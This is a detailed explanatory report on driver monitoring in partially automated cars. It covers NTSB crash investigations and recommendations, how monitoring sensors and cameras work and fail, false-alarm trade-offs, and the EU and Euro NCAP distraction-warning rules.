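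The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against their complacency. The agency traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber went back to using two operators and began monitoring them in real time.

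Investigators faulted both Uber and Vasquez, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### What the NTSB asked for, and what happened

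After investigating the Williston crash, the agency issued highway recommendation H-17-42 in 2017 to the six companies then selling Level 2 cars in the US: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo. It asked them to find a way to "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and to alert drivers who were not engaged, but it did not tell them to use cameras. In a companion recommendation, H-17-41, it asked the same companies to stop their systems from running in conditions they were not designed for.

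By 2019, five of the six had replied, describing what they were doing to keep drivers engaged, but Tesla had not. After Mountain View, the NTSB repeated H-17-42 to six carmakers whose systems still relied on torque alone, and the recommendation remains open. The agency rates five companies' responses as acceptable and one as unacceptable. Ford has never been on the list because it did not make Level 2 cars at the time.

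Asking companies one by one was a weak approach because nobody had defined an adequate monitoring system. In 2020 the NTSB therefore asked NHTSA (H-20-3) and SAE International (H-20-7) to work together on performance standards for driver monitoring that would minimize disengagement, prevent complacency and account for foreseeable misuse. It also asked NHTSA to require systems that met those standards in every new Level 2 car (H-20-4). Beene and Levin (2020) reported that the board called on Apple and other phone makers to do more to keep drivers' attention on the road, and that it attacked federal regulators for having guidelines but no firm rules. Consumer Reports took up the board's complaint that both regulators and manufacturers had ignored its earlier advice.

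SAE never answered. NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE had shown a lack of interest and that NHTSA had enough expertise to write the standards alone. In 2022, NHTSA asked for comments on a long-term plan for its safety ratings that listed driver monitoring among emerging technologies. The NTSB replied that such systems "are far from novel technologies" and that other countries were already rating them. NHTSA kept doing research and presented some first results in public in November 2025.

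In March 2026 the NTSB closed all three of the 2020 recommendations. It marked the two addressed to NHTSA as closed after acceptable action because of the research, and replaced them with a single new one, H-26-4. That status was generous, since six years of work had not produced a standard. The NTSB marked SAE's recommendation as closed after unacceptable action and did not replace it. In H-26-4, the NTSB asks NHTSA to require monitoring without waiting for a standard first, as the earlier recommendations had, and specifies the minimum that the monitoring must do.

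The full set, as NTSB (2026) put it in letters to the three recipients on April 14, is as follows.

| Number | Recipient | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation. They should cover running safety features such as emergency braking and driver monitoring together, designs that keep drivers engaged, complacency and misuse, and top speeds that match what the whole system can handle |
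| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify the carmaker of any crash that it has to report to NHTSA |
| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to record whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received, and any faults |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require driver monitoring in new Level 2 cars that warns about short glances away that add up, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to keep eyes-off-road time to a minimum |
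| H-26-5 | Ford | Build the same monitoring abilities into its new vehicles |
| H-26-6 | Ford | Require emergency braking to be on when BlueCruise is running, and set sensible limits on how far drivers can exceed the speed limit |

The requests about data affect who gets the blame. After the San Antonio crash, the main BlueCruise computer had no record of the collision, and the continuous log of BlueCruise's operation that the car sent to Ford was missing the last five and a half minutes before the impact. In Philadelphia the computer kept only the last two seconds. Investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from the camera's supplier to read the data. Without that help and the tool, the NTSB wrote, neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. A police officer at such a scene can see that a driver failed to brake for a stopped car, but has no way to see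 what the automation did.

The NTSB had also asked for recording requirements in 2017. In 2024 the Department of Transportation and NHTSA listed a plan to start work on them, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025. Recommendation H-26-3 replaces the 2017 requests about recording, and the NTSB classified the response to it as unacceptable on the day it issued the recommendation. Since 2022, the EU has required new car models to record the activation of their safety systems.

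### Where the United States stands

The United States still has no federal standard for driver monitoring. Federal safety standards allow a carmaker to sell a Level 2 car that monitors its driver with a camera, with a torque sensor or not at all. The transport department has published four versions of its policy on automated vehicles, but they address only Level 3 and above, which leaves out the levels at which an ordinary driver has to supervise the car.

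NHTSA can still use its authority over defects, as it did before Tesla's 2023 recall of Autopilot. But it can only do this with one manufacturer at a time, usually after people have been hurt. Other companies have to guess what would be enough, and their systems differ widely. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports now both rate partial automation, but they sometimes disagree about the same car, which the NTSB cited as a reason for authoritative guidance. Both had also rated BlueCruise well compared with its competitors.

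The NTSB asked for answers to its letters within 90 days, by mid-July 2026, but NHTSA is free to decline. Even if NHTSA agreed, the changes would take years. It completed its emergency braking standard in 2024, and carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. Federal policy on driver monitoring since 2017 can fairly be called hands-off, and NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said in the agency's news release (NTSB, 2026) that the country "cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology".

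### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the outcome in Tempe. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, and in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that a human operator can protect a technology in the same way. When a complex system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had limited control over what the system did, which protects the system and the company behind it.

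One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who had little experience of flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish pointed out that relying on automation had left them without the practice they needed, and that it then disconnected at the worst moment. Bainbridge had warned of a similar problem in 1983.

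Tempe seems to fit Elish's idea. A prosecutor cleared the company that had switched off a braking system and taken a colleague out of the car, and the courts convicted its employee. But the idea depends on the person having had limited control, and Vasquez, like every driver in this section, had a working brake pedal. Their control was limited in another way, because supervising an automated system made them less likely to notice a reason to brake. That largely excuses a driver whose thoughts wandered, but it excuses one who was watching television much less.

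In 2025 a jury had to decide what share of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash belonged to the driver and what share to Tesla. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers.

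Tesla replied that McGee was entirely to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and the company argued that no car of that time would have prevented the crash. On August 1, 2025, the federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal and asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026.

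The jury held the driver, McGee, mostly at fault but still awarded about $243 million against Tesla, because punitive damages are meant to change behavior and Tesla's behavior affected every other car. The percentages of fault add up to 100 because the law has to divide the damages, but moral responsibility doesn't have to be divided. McGee can be fully responsible for reaching for his phone, and Tesla can also be fully responsible for a design that let him do it.

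### Why blame is a weak remedy

When investigators name a lapse as a cause, they mean that the crash would probably not have happened without it. A remedy should address whichever cause can be changed reliably, for future cars as well, and that may be a different one. The truck drivers in Williston and Delray Beach also caused those crashes, but nobody proposes to make partial automation safe by getting truck drivers to drive better.

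Blame works as a remedy mainly by deterring people, but deterrence is weak here. The drivers in Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach already risked death, and the threat of a fine or a criminal record would have added almost nothing. Deterrence also works by influencing decisions, and people don't decide to let their minds wander. It can do more when someone else is at risk, as in Tempe and Key Largo, and when the lapse is deliberate, such as starting a video. Even then, it affects only people who believe, when they pick up the phone, that something will go wrong, and each uneventful trip makes that harder to believe.

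The NTSB similarly writes of the "limited effectiveness of directives and warnings" and calls designs that keep drivers engaged a stronger approach. It cites an IIHS survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers, in which the share comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by make. This large difference suggests that lapses do not come only from drivers' character, although part of the gap arises because different makes attract different buyers.

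The agency's findings on drivers' knowledge are less consistent. The 2026 report states that lack of familiarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in any of its Level 2 investigations. In 2017, however, the agency concluded that the Williston driver's use of Autopilot showed "a lack of understanding of system limitations". Perhaps he was familiar with the system but still misunderstood it. This matters because better training would help a driver who misunderstood the system, but not one like the driver in Culver City, who knew what his car could not do and looked away anyway.

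A good objection to this reasoning is that if every lapse is foreseeable and designers are responsible for every foreseeable lapse, drivers seem to be responsible for nothing. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably on her phone, and was doing about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone when she hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. BlueCruise did not make her drink, and she chose to get into the car before any automation was running. People who choose to drive after drinking should answer for it in court. The NTSB listed her impairment first in the probable cause.

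But holding her responsible does not settle what to do about the next drunk driver. In the same report, the NTSB repeated an older recommendation, H-22-22, that NHTSA require all new vehicles to detect alcohol impairment in drivers and to prevent or limit driving when they do. Congress had ordered a rule on such technology, but NHTSA missed the legal deadline. The NTSB wants cars to make this check even though drunk driving has been a crime for generations and draws about as much public blame as any offense on the road.

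## What monitoring systems measure: hands, eyes and attention

No sensor measures attention, so every driver monitoring system infers it from a proxy, such as a hand on the wheel or the direction of the eyes. The inference can fail because the sensor misreads the proxy, for example by missing a hand that is on the wheel. Better sensors reduce these errors, but they don't help when the sensor is right and the driver is still inattentive, since people can hold a wheel or face a windshield without taking in the road.

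### Hands on the wheel

Torque sensors are a cheap way to check whether a driver's hands are on the wheel, because cars with electric power steering need one anyway. But a hand that rests on the rim without pushing or pulling produces almost no torque. In a study that the NTSB cites, drivers using systems of this kind got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Torque alone can't show how many of them had let go and how many were holding the wheel too lightly.

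Anything that pulls on one side of the wheel produces the same signal as a hand. Drivers have hung weights on the rim, and in 2018 NHTSA told the maker of a clip-on weight called Autopilot Buddy to stop selling it. IIHS now includes a test with a weight on the wheel when it rates partial automation systems.

Capacitive sensing detects touch rather than force. A conductive layer in the rim stores a small electric charge, and a nearby hand changes how much it can store, as a finger does on a phone's touchscreen. A light touch is enough, and an ordinary weight hung on the wheel should not trigger it. Its weakness is poor contact. The dashboard-control rules in Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) list cold, dry or calloused fingers and non-conductive gloves among the things that can interfere with touch sensing, and these may also affect a touch-sensitive steering wheel. Drivers can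 get around the sensor without a gadget by keeping one finger on the rim while they read a message.

Neither method is any use for hands-free driving, which is why systems such as BlueCruise depend on a camera.

### Head, eyes and eyelids

The camera films the driver's face, usually under infrared light so that it also works at night. Head pose is the simplest thing to extract from the picture. Software locates landmarks such as the nose and the corners of the eyes and mouth, then calculates which way the head is turned and tilted.

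Drivers often look away from the road without turning their heads. Euro NCAP distinguishes two ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement the head turns and the eyes follow, as when a driver looks out of the passenger window. In a "lizard" movement the eyes move while the face keeps pointing forward, as when a driver glances down at a phone in their lap. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has test drivers perform both, allowing 0.48 seconds for the owl movement and 0.16 seconds for the lizard movement. The test drivers also lean over to reach into the passenger footwell, or twist around to look at the back seat.

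A system that tracked only head pose would miss lizard movements. Under Euro NCAP's scoring, it could earn at most 5 of the 15 points for distraction and none of the 5 for phone use, because every phone test includes a lizard movement. A driver can defeat such a system by facing forward and lowering their eyes, which is how many people look at a phone.

Gaze tracking uses the eyes as well as the head to estimate where a driver is looking. Infrared light leaves a small bright reflection on the cornea, and the pupil shifts relative to that reflection as the eye turns. Software combines this shift with head pose to estimate a line of sight, then assigns that line to a zone of the cabin. Ford's zones include the windshield, the instrument cluster, the center screen, the side windows and the footwells, and only gaze toward the windshield counts as attentive.

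The camera can pick the wrong zone when a driver looks near the edge of one. The Mach-E's camera can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, which the NTSB calculated as about 2.6 inches at the bottom of the windshield. The zones are also a crude guide to where a driver should look. A driver checking the left window for a car in the next lane is driving well, but Ford's system counts the look as off-road. Euro NCAP allows for this by separating looks at mirrors and instruments from looks at places such as the glovebox, and it gives no points for warnings about looks at mirrors or instruments.

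Monitoring systems use eyelid closure to estimate sleepiness. Euro NCAP treats a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep. Drowsiness comes on more gradually, so it is often measured as the share of time, over a minute or more, that the eyes are mostly closed. Euro NCAP sets its drowsiness threshold on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness from one to nine. A system has to detect drowsiness by the time the driver passes level 7, when staying awake starts to take effort. Sleepiness can't be judged from a single frame. In the one image from the San Antonio crash, the driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye half open, but the gaze record shows him looking back and forth between the road and the screen.

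A sleepy driver can stare ahead with open eyes, and a drunk driver usually does. Very dark glasses can hide the eyes altogether. The Mach-E's camera was not designed to detect drowsiness or impairment. Ford's separate drowsiness feature measures how unevenly the driver steers, so it cannot operate while BlueCruise is steering. In *General Safety Regulation*, a study of Level 3 and 4 cars for the European Commission, Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021) concluded that automated driving is likely to cause fatigue and to impair drivers' sense of whether they are fit to drive. If the same holds at Level 2, the Ford's drowsiness check was unavailable when it would have been most useful.

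### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Mach-E north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Ahead of her, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, whose driver was getting out.

The NTSB reconstructed the last two minutes mostly from data the car had sent to Ford. The driver engaged BlueCruise 1 minute 43 seconds before the crash, and it switched to hands-free mode 17 seconds later, at 78 mph. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, when she had been looking away from the road for at least five seconds, the car gave her a visual warning and a chime. Three seconds later, the system recorded her eyes as back on the road.

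A Hyundai Genesis in front of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford's sensors were probably still tracking the Genesis two seconds before the crash. They detected a stationary vehicle in the Ford's lane 0.4 seconds before the crash, and the software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. There is no record of braking or evasive steering by the driver or the car. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph and pushed it into the Prius, and both struck a Toyota Corolla that was passing in the center lane. The Prius and Elantra drivers died. The Ford driver had minor injuries.

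The road had a clear line of sight to the stopped cars from at least 524 feet away, about five seconds of travel at her speed and almost eight at the speed limit. The Genesis may have hidden them for part of that time, but investigators could not determine for how long. They still concluded that the Genesis's swerve was a strong cue and that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to react.

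She told police the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been going no faster than 64 mph. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, roughly double Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, based on a hospital test about three and a half hours later. A blood sample also contained THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, though the level did not show when she had used it.

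For the last five seconds before impact, the monitoring system recorded the driver's gaze as on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. Its camera saved one image, taken two seconds before impact. It shows her sitting upright and facing forward with both eyes open, her forearms apparently resting on the wheel. Her left hand is wrapped around a dark object with a straight lower edge and rounded corners, like a phone. Phone records show a five-second call nine minutes earlier, but no call or text at the time of the crash. Neither the NTSB nor the police could examine the phone's contents, so they could not tell whether she had an app open.

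### A phone in front of the windshield

In November 2024, investigators tested whether the driver monitoring system could have mistaken a look at a phone for a look at the road. They used a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, with a display showing which zone the system assigned to each look. They adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the crash image, then seated a man of similar height to the driver in the same posture. He held a 6-by-3-inch phone so that only its bottom edge was visible, as in the crash image. He looked at one target after another, and the investigators noted the zone for each. They placed the targets at the base of the windshield far enough from the zone's edge to allow for the camera's 4.1-degree error.

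| Where he looked | No phone | Phone held upright | Phone held sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windshield, near its lower edge | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Just below the windshield, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windshield, left | Instruments | Instruments | Alternated between the two |
| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | Hidden by the phone | Hidden by the phone |
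| The phone | No phone present | Windshield | Windshield |

The system measured gaze direction well. It distinguished the windshield from the strip just below it in every case but one, when the driver had to move his head to see past the phone. But a phone raised above the wheel lies on the same line of sight as the road behind it. Without a phone, the system counted a look at the top of the wheel as a look at the instruments, so the phone's extra height is probably why looks at it counted as looks at the road. The camera could not record the phone itself, because it sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face.

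The test used one man, three inches taller than the driver, in a stationary car. It shows that she could have used a phone this way without an alert, and the NTSB concluded no more than that from it. The crash data also fit a drunk driver who was looking at the road without taking it in, because her gaze record would have been the same. The NTSB thought she was probably using a phone, because of the image and because she did not react to the stopped cars although her eyes were facing forward. It took the way she probably held the phone and the earlier alert as a sign that she relied too much on the automation.

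One remedy is to detect the phone. Euro NCAP gives 2.5 of its 25 driver monitoring points for detecting what it calls advanced phone use. This includes phones held high on the wheel, between 9 and 11 o'clock or 1 and 3 o'clock, and phones held up in front of the windshield, except in the area straight ahead of the driver. The listed positions therefore leave out the top center of the wheel and the part of the windshield behind it, where a phone is hardest to distinguish from the road. The steering wheel is not visible in the Philadelphia image, so it is unclear whether a car with full marks would have detected her phone.

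### Which drivers the camera works for

Cameras also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a hat brim or narrow eyes, and these affect some drivers far more than others. Euro NCAP awards monitoring points only to systems that cope with the full range of conditions it lists.

| Condition | Range | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 16 to 80 | Work |
| Body size | Small woman (5th percentile) to large man (95th percentile) | Work |
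| Skin tone | All six types on the Fitzpatrick scale | Work |
| Eyelid opening | 6 to 12 millimeters | Work |
| Light | 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux in daylight | Work |
| Facial hair and masks | Short or long beards; protective face masks | Work |
| Glasses that let through over 70% of the camera's light | Including thick rims | Work |
| Sunglasses that let through under 15% | | Work, or notify the driver |
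| Hats, long fringes, thick eyelash makeup, a hand at the top of the wheel | | Work, or notify the driver |

The figures for glasses refer to the wavelength the camera uses, so lenses that look black to a person may be nearly clear to an infrared camera. When something blocks the camera, the car must notify the driver by sight or sound within ten seconds. It may play the sound only once per journey, but a visual notice must stay on or keep reappearing. Without the notice, a driver might rely on a monitor that had stopped working. But a driver who wants to avoid monitoring can use the notice to confirm that covering the camera has worked.

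Most of the evidence comes from the carmaker, which sends Euro NCAP a technical dossier at least two months before testing. The laboratory then spot-checks the dossier with a test driver who must fall within the listed ranges and wears a randomly chosen accessory. For most kinds of distraction, the driver looks at half of the specified locations. These checks can catch a false claim about detecting glances at the footwell, but a few test drivers cannot show that a system works equally well for all six skin types. Euro NCAP also requires only that the system function across each range, so a compliant system could still be less accurate for some people than for others.

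### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Even if the Philadelphia driver was looking at the road, the driver could have been thinking about something else, which researchers call cognitive distraction. This may matter a great deal for supervisors, since Dewis and colleagues traced most of the extra misses of rare targets to mind-wandering.

Gaze is a poor guide to a driver's attention and can even be misleading. When researchers give drivers a demanding mental task on a motorway, the drivers look around less and keep their eyes more on the center of the road. A system that counts time spent looking ahead would rate them as more attentive than before. Engineers could treat this narrowed gaze as a warning sign, but drivers also look straight ahead on an empty, straight road or when following a truck closely in the rain. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also widen in the dark and shrink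 in oncoming headlights. Uneven steering can indicate distraction, but not when the car steers itself.

Drivers can detect a hazard and still not act because they expect the car to deal with it, as described in a 2018 study by Victor and others that the NTSB cites. These drivers are paying attention, so a camera pointed at their eyes cannot reveal that they are wrong about what the automation will do.

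Huysamen and colleagues reported to the European Commission in 2021 that technical limitations prevented continuous and reliable monitoring of cognitive attention, drowsiness and what else the driver was doing. They were studying higher levels of automation, but the cameras and drivers' faces are much the same at Level 2. The EU's first distraction rules leave out cognitive distraction. The European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems*, written to prepare those rules, defines the technology by its ability to recognize "the driver's level of visual attention to the traffic situation".

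The technical limitations are the most likely reason for the omission. Type approval also depends on tests that any laboratory can repeat. A test driver can look at the glovebox for four seconds on request, and video can confirm it, but nobody can confirm that a test driver is daydreaming. The problem remains. In March 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its own version of the EU rule, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) describes that version's target as prolonged distraction of the driver's "visual focus".

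### Misses and false alarms

A monitoring system can miss a lapse, as Ford's probably did in Philadelphia, or raise a false alarm about a driver who is fine. False alarms are a particular problem when the state it is meant to detect is rare, even if the system is accurate.

The NTSB wants alcohol detection in every new car. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver is drunk on 1 trip in 1,000, and that a detector flags 95% of drunk drivers and 1% of sober ones. In 100,000 trips, it would flag 95 of the 100 drunk drivers and 999 of the 99,900 sober ones. Only about 9% of the 1,094 flagged drivers would be drunk.

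The same detector would do well with a more common state. If the state occurred on 1 trip in 10, the detector would flag 9,500 drivers correctly and 900 wrongly, so 91% of its alerts would be right. Looking away from the road is much more common than drunk driving, so a useful distraction warning is easier to build than a useful alcohol detector, even before considering how hard it is to detect alcohol from a face.

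Whether 95 correct flags justify 999 false ones depends on how the car responds. Crashes involving a drunk driver killed 12,429 people in the US in 2023, and a mistaken warning light is only a minor inconvenience to a sober driver. But the NTSB recommends systems that can prevent or limit driving, and a car that will not start could leave a sober person stranded at night.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the system acts, but then it will miss more drunk drivers. Suppose a stricter setting wrongly flagged 0.1% of sober drivers and caught 60 of the 100 drunk ones. It would still flag about 100 sober drivers, so most of its alerts would be wrong, and it would miss 40 drunk drivers instead of 5.

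Euro NCAP requires carmakers to report the true positive rate, which is the share of real lapses that the system detects. In the example that rate is 95%, which does not reflect the 999 false flags. Euro NCAP checks for false alarms separately, on a public-road drive where the test driver notes every irrelevant warning. It can withhold or withdraw points if a feature causes serious driver acceptance problems. Such a drive should expose a system that gives false warnings at every exit ramp, but probably not one that misreads only certain faces.

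Some owners allege in a class action that the driver camera in some Hyundai models gives false distraction alarms and can make the car brake in traffic (Richards, 2026, *Hyundai class action alleges driver monitoring camera triggers false alerts*). The allegations are unproven. An unnecessary chime is a nuisance, but unnecessary braking on a busy road could cause the kind of crash that monitoring is supposed to prevent.

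## When a glance becomes a lapse: the EU and Euro NCAP limits

A driver monitoring camera tracks whether the driver's eyes are on the road, on the center screen or closed, but someone has to decide how much of this counts as a lapse. Drivers need to check their mirrors and speedometer, so a rule against every look away from the road would be useless. The EU and Euro NCAP both set limits in seconds, which a laboratory can check with a clock. The BlueCruise crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024 is a good case for testing those limits because the car recorded where its driver was looking five times a second until the impact.

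### The EU drowsiness warning

The EU dealt with sleepiness first. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* has applied since July 2022 and covers vehicles that can go faster than 70 km/h (43 mph). The car must warn a driver who has reached level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". It may also warn at level 7, when the driver is sleepy but stays awake without effort.

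The car can infer sleepiness from the driving, without a camera. A drowsy driver makes fewer of the tiny steering corrections an alert driver makes and more large, sudden ones, and the car wanders more within its lane. City driving involves too much turning for this method to work, and fatigue mostly sets in on long drives at a steady speed, so the warning system only has to be active above 70 km/h.

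The regulation also lets carmakers define situations in which the system turns itself off. A drowsiness warning could therefore stop working when the car takes over the steering, as Ford's does.

Nobody can become drowsy on request, and the Commission concluded that no fixed set of tests could fully check a drowsiness warning system. Instead, the carmaker runs its own trials with at least ten people, either in a simulator or on the road with a backup ready to take over. It then calculates the system's sensitivity for each person, meaning the share of drowsy episodes that produced a warning. The carmaker can report either the average or the level that the system reaches for 95% of the participants. The Commission prefers the second, which makes sense because an average can hide the system's complete failure for some drivers. A system that caught every episode in five people and none in the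 other five would still average 50%.

Sensitivity, like Euro NCAP's true positive rate, does not measure false alarms. A separate clause requires carmakers to keep errors to a minimum in real driving.

### The EU distraction warning

To warn about distraction, a car has to detect where the driver is looking. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) divide the driver's view into three areas, and only looking into the third counts as distraction.

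| Area | What it contains | Does looking there count? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The roof, and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right | No |
| 2 | The windshield and windows, plus a margin of 10 degrees around them | No |
| 3 | Anything else more than 30 degrees below eye level, such as the driver's lap or the gear shifter | Yes |

At 50 km/h (31 mph) or more, the car must warn the driver once their gaze has stayed in Area 3 for 3.5 seconds. From 20 km/h (12 mph) up to 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. The carmaker can add up to 1.5 seconds for difficult conditions declared in its documentation. The warning must be visible, and the driver must also be able to hear or feel it. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

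Because the limits are set in seconds, the distance a car travels before it has to warn the driver depends on its speed. Under the 3.5-second limit, that distance is 49 meters at 50 km/h and 126 meters at 130 km/h. Just below 50 km/h, where the limit is 6 seconds, it is 82 meters, which is farther than at 50 km/h.

A driver can also stare out of the side window for ten seconds without a warning, because the window is in Area 2. A phone held up in front of the windshield, as the Philadelphia driver's probably was, is in Area 2 as well. The UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2023) describes Area 3 as the place where a driver would look at something distracting, such as a handheld phone. That fits a phone in the lap, but not one held up in front of the windshield. Exempting the windows is defensible, though, because drivers have to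 look through them for other traffic, and a warning for doing so would be a false alarm.

A carmaker may also have the distraction warning switch off automatically while a Level 2 system with its own suitable driver monitoring is running. The limits for much of the driving in a partially automated car therefore come mainly from UN Regulation No. 171.

### How the EU test works

The laboratory needs only one test driver, who has no glasses, hat, mask or beard unless the carmaker chooses to allow them. The driver looks at a spot in each of 14 zones, from the left knee to the infotainment display, once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h. Before each look, the system must have rated the driver undistracted for at least 15 seconds. The driver then keeps looking at the spot until the car gives a warning or until three seconds after the warning was due. The look counts as missed if the car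 gives no warning within 4 seconds at the higher speed or 6.5 seconds at the lower, including half a second for measurement error.

If the car misses a look, the laboratory repeats it up to twice, with the driver acting out a different distraction each time. The car fails only if it misses both repeats. The Commission allows the repeats because the system has to interpret human behavior, which is never completely predictable.

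The repeats make the test fairly forgiving of occasional misses. A system that misses one look in five at random has a 0.8% chance of missing the same spot three times running, so across 14 zones at two speeds it would pass about 80% of the time. A system that misses one in ten would pass about 97% of the time. The test will catch consistent failures, such as a camera that can never see the driver's eyes during a look at the glovebox and so misses all three times.

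The test uses only long, unbroken looks away from the road, so it doesn't measure how a system handles repeated glances. A system that restarted its count whenever the driver glanced up for a fifth of a second could pass.

### Why the Commission started low

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023), to which the annexes belong, explains why the rule covers only long looks. Drivers differ and sit in different positions, the technology was immature, and there was little experience with it on the market. The Commission therefore wanted requirements that were "realistic and attainable" and left carmakers room to develop better systems. It had used the same phrase about the drowsiness warning two years earlier.

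There is a good case for starting with a lenient limit. These are type approval requirements, so a carmaker that cannot meet them cannot sell the car. A demanding limit might have pushed carmakers to fit crude systems that chimed constantly, and drivers would have switched them off. But a legal minimum can easily become the level that carmakers design for. The regulation explains why the limit is lenient, but not why it is 3.5 seconds in particular. The Department for Transport noted that the Commission had prepared no impact assessment for this proposal, only for the regulations it amends, and thought the warning's overall effect was "difficult to establish".

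The Commission described these rules as a first stage. By July 2027 it is due to adopt further requirements that keep up with the technology. For these, it listed intermittent distraction, cognitive distraction, body movements such as turning toward the back seat, and technical means of preventing distraction.

In the first stage, the distraction warning became compulsory for new vehicle types on 7 July 2024 and for all new vehicles, including trucks and buses, on 7 July 2026 (Norman, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars*). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (European Commission, 2026) gives makers of small-series and special-purpose vehicles two more years to adapt.

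Other countries can now adopt the same rules. In March 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum voted 35 to none to adopt UN Regulation No. 182 on drowsiness warnings, which is based on the EU's 2021 text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the same result for UN Regulation No. 183, which follows the EU's distraction rule. In June, GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) listed both as expected to enter into force on 20 October 2026. A Council decision in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that the UN regulations will bind the EU too. The EU distraction rule's drafters regarded it as a starting point, and a country that adopts Regulation 183 as it stands also adopts the rule's gap around repeated glances.

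### What Euro NCAP counts

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards up to 25 points for driver monitoring. Of these, 15 are for brief inattention that the driver can reverse at once, and 10 are for states, such as sleepiness, that the driver cannot recover from without stopping.

| State | How Euro NCAP defines it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road ahead lasting 3 to 4 seconds | 5 |
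| Short distraction | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 | 5 |
| Phone use | Short distraction in which the driver keeps looking at a phone | 5 |
| Drowsiness | Above level 7 on the Karolinska scale | 2 |
| Other impairment, such as alcohol | No fixed measure | 2 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 2 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | 2 |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes not back on the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or closed for 6 seconds or more | 2 |

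The two definitions of an unresponsive driver are consistent. A driver who looks away for 3 seconds, gets a warning and ignores it for 3 more has gone 6 seconds without seeing the road, the same as a driver whose eyes have been closed for 6 seconds.

Long distraction has 3 points for looks at things unrelated to driving and 2 for looks at mirrors and instruments. Short distraction has 2 points for each of these kinds and 1 for looks that move between several places. The points are split between warning the driver and making the car's safety systems react sooner. A car gets no partial credit within a type of movement. In one type, the driver turns their head toward five places unrelated to driving, including both side windows and the passenger's face, and a system that detects only four of them scores nothing for that movement.

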